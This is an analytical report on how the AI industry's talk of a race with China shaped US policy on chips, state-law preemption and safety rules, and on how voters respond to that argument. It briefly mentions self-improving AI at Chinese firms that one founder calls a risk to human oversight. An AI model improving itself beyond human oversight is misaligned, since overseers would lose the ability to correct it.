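The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sam Altman of OpenAI had claimed, at a 2017 meeting with American intelligence officials, that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and had asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, which summarises the magazine's account, Altman repeated the claim over time, and when officials asked for his source he answered, "I've heard things." One official investigated and concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

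Futurism interprets the official as saying that Altman made the whole thing up, but the quotation doesn't show that, since a salesman may believe a rumour that helps him. China published its national AI plan that same year, so a rumour of something bigger and more secret wasn't absurd.

The New Yorker also described an idea that people at OpenAI called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid an arms race. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, reportedly suggested playing China, Russia and other powers against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". The company dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*,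 OpenAI called this account of the countries plan "ridiculous" and said that people had only discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between countries.

Altman's pitch is weak evidence that industry talk influenced Washington, because there is no sign that the government gave OpenAI money in response. OpenAI later raised its money from private investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft. But Altman was talking to people whose job was to check such claims, and one of them did, while later versions of the argument went to audiences less likely to ask for a source.

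### Schmidt's commission

Congress itself asked for the next round of advice, which came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 it warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, the commission called for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

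The government did some of this. The Pentagon's AI budget request a little more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, far less than a fivefold increase. The Biden administration restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind those restrictions, had worked at the commission.

There is suggestive evidence that the commission influenced policy, since it made its recommendations before the government acted, and the one about chipmaking equipment was quite specific. But the Pentagon had wanted to work with technology companies before the commission reported. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he called on them to help the military with AI. The report may have helped the Pentagon get money for something it already meant to do.

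The commission also gave the argument official standing that Altman's pitch lacked. A company seeking a military contract could now cite a public body's findings, even though people from the industry had helped write them.

### The chip controls of October 2022

Transformer, citing WIRED, reports that a group of former colleagues from the think tank CSET and the White House science office did the key work of designing the 2022 export controls. The group included Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had earlier studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Chhabra and Buchanan later advised the White House on technology.

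Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, gives a similar account in The Cairo Review. He says that former CSET officials in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. In the autumn of 2022 Sullivan gave a speech in Washington linking advanced computing to national security, which Triolo thinks set the stage for the next two years of restrictions.

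This is strong evidence of influence, since people who had worked on these ideas outside government helped turn them into rules. But they came from research institutes, not AI companies, and the evidence that AI companies brought about the 2022 controls is weak. Many of the companies the controls affected most, such as Nvidia and the equipment maker Applied Materials, lost business. Anthropic now supports the controls, and Clark, one of its founders, had helped draw attention to computing power as a way to govern AI. But Amodei's essay on an entente and Aschenbrenner's on superintelligence came out two years after the controls.

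It is also unclear how much the officials were thinking about AGI. Transformer says that fear of AGI was part of the reason for Biden's policy of containment. But by its own account, the belief that AGI would arrive suddenly and give its owner lasting dominance became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. In Triolo's more conventional account, officials worried that China would use the chips in supercomputers that model weapons, and that its civilian companies would share technology with its army. Triolo thinks the officials largely misunderstood how Chinese AI companies work, but these worries could still have been their real reasons. An official could have supported the controls on these grounds without having any opinion about superintelligence.

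Fear of losing a race to AGI better explains what Biden's officials did later. Transformer quotes reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with the president's top advisers "came back to China". Those advisers produced the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule meant to keep restricted chips from Chinese companies anywhere in the world. By then Amodei and others were publicly arguing for such limits, which is suggestive evidence that companies had some influence. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

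### What senators said

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looks for the industry's influence in what senators said. She studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted passages of testimony, most about three lines long, by theme.

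Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism". She argues that senators adopted these ideas from the industry, and that the ideas made strict regulation seem impossible or un-American.

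Her best evidence concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

Leach's evidence about China is less persuasive, because the industry witnesses she quotes on foreign rivals testified after the senator she uses as her example. She writes that senators took up the link between American values and unfettered AI after industry representatives had laid it out, and she cites Senator Chris Coons. He said at the first hearing that China wanted its AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened democracy. William Dally of Nvidia, who wanted to preserve "the U.S. lead", testified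 at the third hearing, and Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, who warned against copying Chinese regulation, at the fifth. Similarly, Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and Dally used the same image at the third. The senators may have heard these ideas earlier from lobbyists or read them in the press, but they can't have got them from this later testimony.

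Leach says the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but if there were 21 witnesses, ten would be slightly less than half. The others included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Blumenthal rejected a pause at the hearing where they testified, saying that AI had become a "gold rush". That reason has more to do with competition between companies than with China.

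The hearings are therefore good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but weak evidence that the executives had persuaded the senators about China. A better test would compare what the same senators said before and after they met people from the industry.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the programme's supplies a "DX" rating, making them a national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

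Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reports that the commissioner Michael Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. That is sensible advice if a rival can hide its work. But it also means that a lack of evidence is no reason to doubt that there is a race. And it means relying less on the intelligence agencies, though an intelligence official had seen through Altman's claim in 2017.

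When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. This explains who he thinks should have AGI if somebody must, but not why it should be built as fast as possible, as the commission was proposing.

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). For *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence of this. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommended building it. Lovely found plenty about China's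 wish to lead the world in AI and to withstand American restrictions, but a country could want both without trying to build AGI.

The report also says that the United States and China are "neck and neck" in important new technologies in general, with the leader varying from one technology to another. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the phrase.

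Lovely asks why the commission left out solid evidence that China is racing, if it had any, though he doesn't claim to know that China isn't. The evidence may be classified, since the commissioners received classified briefings and can put some of their findings in a classified annex. But if they had seen secret proof of a Chinese AGI project, Kuiken would have had little need to tell them to act without waiting for the intelligence agencies.

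Lovely also found technical mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. It defines AGI both as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Because these standards differ, it would be hard to say when the programme had succeeded. The mistakes are evidence against the commission's expertise. They are also weak evidence against the idea that the industry wrote the proposal, since someone from OpenAI would probably have caught the error about the company.

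The week before the report came out, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap". The report included information only up to 11 October 2024, so his speech probably came too late to affect it. Aschenbrenner's essay, published in June, came early enough that it could have influenced the report. Kuiken explained the choice of AGI by saying that it "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which suggests that he took the goal from what the companies said they were doing.

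The case therefore suggests that the industry influenced the commission, but it is weak evidence that the industry influenced the government. The commission can only advise. In February 2025 its members were still circulating the report while Congress was mostly busy with the budget, and the plan Trump released in July emphasized other things.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks said that R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung" American companies. But Trump revoked the order before Washington had time to react to R1, so Sacks was using the model to defend a decision that Trump had already made.

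Randall Schriver, vice-chair of the commission behind the Manhattan Project proposal, told Axios that the timing of R1's release was "really quite helpful" because the administration was considering tighter export controls. Triolo thought R1 showed how little the existing controls had achieved. Clark, by then at Anthropic, said in May that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities, though it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

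DeepSeek's release of R1, in which American lobbyists had no part, made the race argument more believable. It may have contributed to the US government's decision to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. But people cited R1 in support of policies they already favoured, so its release can't explain why the government chose one policy over another.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer federal rules, faster construction and more government purchases of AI. It also discourages state regulation and promotes the use of American technology abroad.

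OpenAI had sent the White House proposals for the plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The plan includes the first two, but Transformer's list of its main measures doesn't include copyright. Anthropic also mentioned national security in its submission, but it asked for tests of dangerous abilities and strict limits on chip exports to China. Its view of exports had much less support among Trump's advisers, who wanted American chips to spread.

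Those advisers came from the technology industry. Sacks had been an executive at PayPal and had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had worked at Scale AI. Helberg became an under secretary of state. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. The fund raised $239 million, so these gifts explain much less than the appointments do.

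This is strong evidence that people from the industry shaped the plan. The evidence that talk of a race shaped it is only suggestive, because investors in technology companies would probably have wanted fewer rules and more sales even if China had no AI companies. Talk of a race did give them an argument that could appeal to people with no interest in helping the industry, so it may have mattered more for winning support than for deciding what the plan would do.

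### What Washington might have done anyway

China's own conduct is the most obvious alternative explanation to industry influence. American officials could read China's 2017 AI plan for themselves, but even then industry helped to interpret it. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to it with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race.

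But China's 2017 AI plan doesn't describe a race to superintelligence. It set a target of one trillion yuan for the country's AI industry in 2030, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion. He cites a higher forecast, $224 billion, for the American market that year. The plan also promised laws and ethical standards for AI. It gave Washington a good reason to compete over AI, but it was little evidence that China was trying to build something that would let it dominate the world.

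Many people in Washington were also suspicious of China long before they thought about AI. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI has existed since 2000. In the same 2024 report, it asked Congress to end duty-free entry for cheap goods bought online, remove tax breaks for investment in some Chinese companies, and supervise Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. AI companies had no obvious part in those proposals. The commission would probably have recommended a tough line on China in AI whatever Altman or Wang had said, though it might not have put AGI first.

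Hostility to China explains why Washington wanted to beat it at AI, but not the methods Washington chose. Biden's and Trump's officials both believed in a race with China, yet they adopted different policies on chips. Their choice of advisers explains the difference better, since Biden's included researchers who had studied how to control computing power and Trump's included investors who wanted American companies to sell more of it.

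## How the race argument is used against restrictions

For most of the past decade, technology companies that wanted to avoid a rule have warned that it would help China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief behind such warnings the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any danger that oversight could prevent. The warnings are easy to document because companies want legislators and voters to hear them, but it is much harder to show that any of them stopped a rule.

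### From facial recognition to SB 1047

In an early example from 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about facial recognition and spoke of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. Senators were asking whether companies like his needed stricter rules, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained personal data on millions of Facebook users. His testimony may have made no difference, since Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for years before it and passed none in the next few years. The AI Now Institute found people using the same argument against privacy rules more widely.

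In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, used the race argument against AI safety regulation as a whole. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. The essay didn't target a particular bill, so its influence can't be judged by a vote.

Andreessen has, however, described how policymakers react when he makes the point in person. According to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion article published in Responsible Statecraft before the 2024 election, he says that policymakers in Washington start out in favour of regulating AI. When he mentions China, they begin to say that American companies must succeed and that "we need to beat the Chinese". His is the only account of these conversations, and politicians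 often agree with whoever they are talking to. The article also quotes Shakeel Hashim, who reasons that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot because it works. The lobbyists may well believe that it does, but lobbyists also spend money on campaigns that fail.

Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, came closer to giving the argument as his own reason. He said that to preserve American dominance in technology, his party wouldn't support any meaningful regulation of AI. But Republicans often oppose new business rules that have nothing to do with China.

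In 2024, opponents used the argument against California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it singled out the largest models without regard to how risky their uses were. The campaign got the result it wanted, but Newsom's stated reason wasn't about China, and opponents had also made economic arguments about innovation.

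Meta has spent much more promoting the argument. Responsible Statecraft reports that the company had spent over $85 million on an advocacy group called the American Edge Project, whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". In 2025 the group ran another series on Facebook and television, telling viewers that the country must "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead.

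Kelly's remark about state laws is a prediction that one could try to check by looking at what such laws cost companies. The phrase "pro-China legislation" is closer to an accusation, because a legislator who hears it has to defend her loyalty as well as her bill, and evidence about compliance costs won't help her much in defending her loyalty.

### The submissions of March 2025

When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, companies could cite competition with China to seek government help as well as to oppose regulation. OpenAI's submission warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited China in support of every request. The company asked for relief from state AI laws, looser copyright rules and faster construction of data centres.

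These requests relate to competition with China in different ways. A copyright ruling could deny an American company books and articles that a Chinese company uses freely. A slow permit can delay a data centre by years. State AI laws cover subjects from deepfakes to hiring software, and most would have no obvious effect on who builds the best model. Citing China for every request gave officials little help in deciding which ones mattered.

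Google used milder language. Abiri notes that it described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". That claim could justify almost any policy, including a strict one, though Google was not asking for strict rules.

The final plan favoured OpenAI on data centres and state laws. The White House could do less for the company on copyright, because American courts decide whether training on copyrighted work is lawful.

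### The fight over state laws

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". According to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the mood was starkly different from the Senate's 2023 AI hearings, which had focused on regulation. The institute, a free-market think tank, was itself part of the campaign against restrictions. Adam Thierer, one of its fellows, told a House committee that excessive state and European rules would "undercut our nation's efforts to stay ahead of China", and asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on excessive AI regulation.

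Two weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes supporters of this moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium carried the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

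In the Senate, the sponsors replaced the ban with a financial penalty. A state that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Hours before passing the budget bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

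The idea had more support among senators than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was going to lose, though he hadn't changed his mind about China. But the clause still failed, even though the industry had pressed the China argument about as hard as it could on a Congress with a sympathetic majority.

Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) lists some of the laws the moratorium would have blocked. A Utah law stops mental-health chatbots from advertising to their users. Others require AI companions to disclose that they aren't human, or forbid the use of AI to make pornographic fakes, including of children. The institute, a conservative group that opposed the moratorium, chose examples that suited its case. Still, the moratorium's supporters had to convince senators that laws like these would help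 China win, which was understandably difficult.

Republican leaders tried again later in 2025 with the annual defence bill, which might have seemed a better fit for a measure about China. That attempt also failed, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). Trump then signed an executive order directing David Sacks and the head of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. Andreessen Horowitz quickly published its own nine-part proposal. The order returned the issue to Congress, since a president can't repeal state laws by himself.

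### Super PACs and the White House

By then the industry was also spending on elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and another for candidates in state elections.

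The influence of such a group would be hard to measure even with a full list of its wins and losses. A super PAC can support candidates who would have won anyway, and a legislator who fears its money may quietly drop a bill before any vote. This deterrence could be the larger effect, but it leaves almost no record.

Senior officials were making the same argument by this time. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused AI development for safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. is the People's Republic of China). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the trade-off most openly, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. Kelly, of the American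 Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

The administration wasn't united, though. In June 2026 some White House officials were considering an executive order to create a formal safety review of the most advanced models before release. *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours safety rules, describes the disagreement in one of its questions. Some leaders in the executive branch wanted the government to focus on helping American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, while others had more recently begun to worry that releasing a powerful model without review could endanger national security.

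Trump sided with the first group in September, when he cited the lead over China in rejecting Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. This time he used the argument against a restriction that several heads of AI companies said they would accept. People at OpenAI were on both sides, since Sam Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay while Brockman had helped found the super PAC. So others now use the argument too, and the companies that promoted it can't necessarily stop them when it becomes inconvenient.

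### China as a reason for rules

Legislators in both parties use the race to justify very different policies, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from coal-mining Kentucky, cited China's new coal-fired power plants as evidence that America was about to lose. Others have used China to argue for restrictions. In May 2026, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). In a letter to the administration, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, described a "dual mandate" to win the race and to deal with serious security problems along the way.

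Companies that cite China in favour of a restriction usually want it to apply to others, as Anthropic's proposed limits on chip exports and distillation would. But the tests for dangerous abilities that Anthropic requested for the AI Action Plan would apply to its own models.

Rules that bind American AI companies can still appeal to people who want to beat China. In a June 2026 AIPI poll of 1,007 likely voters, 70% supported making companies protect their models against theft by foreign governments and 14% opposed it, even though the question included critics' warning that this could slow development. Asked to choose a priority for AI policy, 71% picked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage, while 17% picked giving developers the freedom to innovate. Industry campaigns present these two goals as the same.

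### What voters make of the argument

Many Americans accept the premise. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of adults think it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Adults who think China is ahead outnumber those who think the United States is ahead by three to one, though many aren't sure. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race for dominance.

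If the argument persuaded people that rules would make the US lose the race, support for rules should fall when a pollster mentions China. Some pollsters ask about rules without mentioning a rival. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes one such poll, which Gallup ran with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Others include the China argument in the question. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people before and after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The table compares several results.

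| Survey | Choice offered | Rival mentioned | Favours rules | Favours fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | None | 80% | 9% |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Oppose or support blocking state AI rules for ten years | None | 55% | 18% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Support or oppose formal safety review of advanced models | None | 65% | 19% |
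| AIPI, June 2026 | Review models before release, or help companies develop AI quickly | "Foreign competitors" | 69% | 19% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Support or oppose safety standards shared with other countries | China | 55% | 26% |
| America's New Majority Project, before the prompt | Limit rapid AI development, or allow it | None | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after the prompt | The same choice | China | 50% | 33% |

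Support is lowest in the questions that name China, but this is weak evidence that mentioning China reduces support, because the questions differ in other ways. In the AIPI poll, shared standards might be less popular than a domestic review because some people dislike international agreements, or because respondents were also told that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies.

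The two rows from America's New Majority Project are the best sign that the argument can change minds. After respondents saw the prompt, support for limits fell by 16 percentage points and support for rapid development rose by 14. But everyone saw the prompt, so there was no comparison group. Respondents answered the same question before and after it, so they may have guessed what the pollster was looking for. The prompt also gave only one side, and limits still led by 17 points afterward. The project's published summary gives neither a sample size nor a date.

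A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (GovAI, 2019) reports one that GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, included in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article in which a national security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read one in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, or one that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

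The messages from the official and Hawking did little to change people's opinions, but Musk's warning led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. This suggests that fear of a race may be more persuasive than the wish to win one, at least for a warning from Musk in 2018.

The experiment doesn't settle whether talk of China lowers support for AI rules. The researchers asked about military spending and about cooperation with China, and only the second touched on safety standards. The control group also read about an arms race, so the comparison shows the effect of a call to stay ahead but not the effect of mentioning China. A better test would describe the same AI safety bill to everyone, add the China objection for a random half, and compare support between the two groups. Some of those who read the objection could also read a reply to it, since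 voters in a real campaign would probably hear both.

Other polls have asked people about losing the lead to China, the outcome that industry warns of. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, the same firm had found majorities both for stricter rules at home and for keeping America's lead. People who want both may doubt that a safety rule would make the country lose its lead.

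The wording of such questions can produce almost opposite headlines. TechNet, which represents technology executives, published *New Poll* (2025) in early June 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium. It reported that 76% of voters preferred a single national policy on AI development and that 70% were concerned China could beat the United States. Two weeks later, the Institute for Family Studies found only 18% in favour of blocking state laws. Both results can be right. Many people would like one national standard, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with one, and TechNet's headline question didn't cover that.

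Voters also don't readily reward politicians for making the argument. Toscano and Stone showed people an unattributed statement by David Sacks that America must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and cut red tape. In their national sample, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. A statement by Pope Leo about the moral duties of people who build AI won 60% agreement. In another part of the survey, respondents read about a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. In all six states the researchers studied closely, voters were less likely to back a candidate who supported limits on state AI regulation. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly objected.

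Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which participants rated messages as they heard them. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They had accepted the industry's premise and concluded that the rules should cover China too. The finding is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the firm was looking for messages that would win support for safety rules. It is also somewhat at odds with the poll by America's New Majority Project, in which 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep such an agreement.

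### Attention and votes

Lobbyists can succeed by persuading a few legislators rather than most voters. In one field experiment, researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that emails with a story got 30% more engagement than emails that only introduced the organisation. Some stories were about growing competition between the United States and China, and others were about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

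The 30% figure covers both kinds of story, so it doesn't estimate the effect of mentioning China. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for an online seminar. The experiment shows that a story can get a legislator's attention, which is very useful to lobbyists, but it can't show how anyone voted afterwards.

An executive order is easier to win than a law because its supporters have to convince only the president, and Trump already agreed with them about China and had advisers from the industry. In Congress, opponents of regulation usually get what they want if nothing passes. Congress passed no law in 2023, 2024 or 2025 that required safety tests of frontier models, but it seldom passes major laws on technology, so that might have happened even if nobody had mentioned China. The two attempts in 2025 to block state AI laws are a better test of the argument, because the people using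 it needed votes to change the law, and they lost both times.

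## Whether China is racing, and whether American talk has pushed it

Opponents of AI rules say that China will win if the United States slows down. Critics such as Ó hÉigeartaigh fear that saying so could push China into a race. Both claims depend on what China has done. China could be racing for its own reasons, and American talk could have changed its policies without starting a race.

### Plans

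In its 2017 plan, China's State Council set targets for the size of the AI industry and aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also wanted AI to help with military command and equipment. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, describes the goals for 2030 as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries, such as health care, farming and manufacturing.

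The government's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to get existing industries to use a new technology, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that gets electricity second still gets most of the benefit, so leaders who think of AI this way have less reason to insist on being first.

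Chinese leaders still care a great deal about AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that can help a huge number of industries, and that it is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI. In it the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this to mean that the government hasn't committed to any approach, which is a fair reading of such cautious wording. Still, the mention is a change from the AI+ Initiative, which left AGI out seven months earlier.

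The Chinese term for AGI in these documents, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. A more literal translation is "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a tool with many uses than a machine that can outthink people. An American who sees "AGI" in a translated plan may read too much into it. But Chinese founders also use the term for AI as capable as people, so the term alone doesn't show how ambitious a plan is.

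### Money and computing power

A government could fund superintelligence without mentioning it in its published plans. According to RAND, the Chinese state has set up an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, and local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen support their own laboratories. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are investing tens of billions of dollars. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners planned to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on a single project, Stargate. RAND concludes that private companies have driven most of the growth in Chinese AI, with help from the state.

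The distribution of China's computing power is better evidence of whether it is racing than its budget. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, it would have good reason to give most of them to one or two laboratories. Transformer finds no concerted move to do this. The government is building a national network to pool public and private data centres, but this would let more people use the computers rather than reserve them for one project. RAND criticises the state for allocating chips inefficiently. According to figures quoted in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, China has nearly 1,000 large language models, which suggests that its computing power is spread rather thinly.

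Beijing has also been willing to accept delays. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. A government that thought a few months could decide which country dominated the world would probably not have waited. But the wait delayed product launches rather than research, and officials may have become more impatient since.

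### What the companies want

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government:

- **DeepSeek.** A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 showed that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to Thompson. The company hopes to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*.
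- **Zhipu AI**, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that they would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports. He considers this a critical path to AGI, though also a risk to human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.
- **Alibaba.** In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.
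- **Tencent.** Its chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

Some of this talk reaches the government directly. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI models, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

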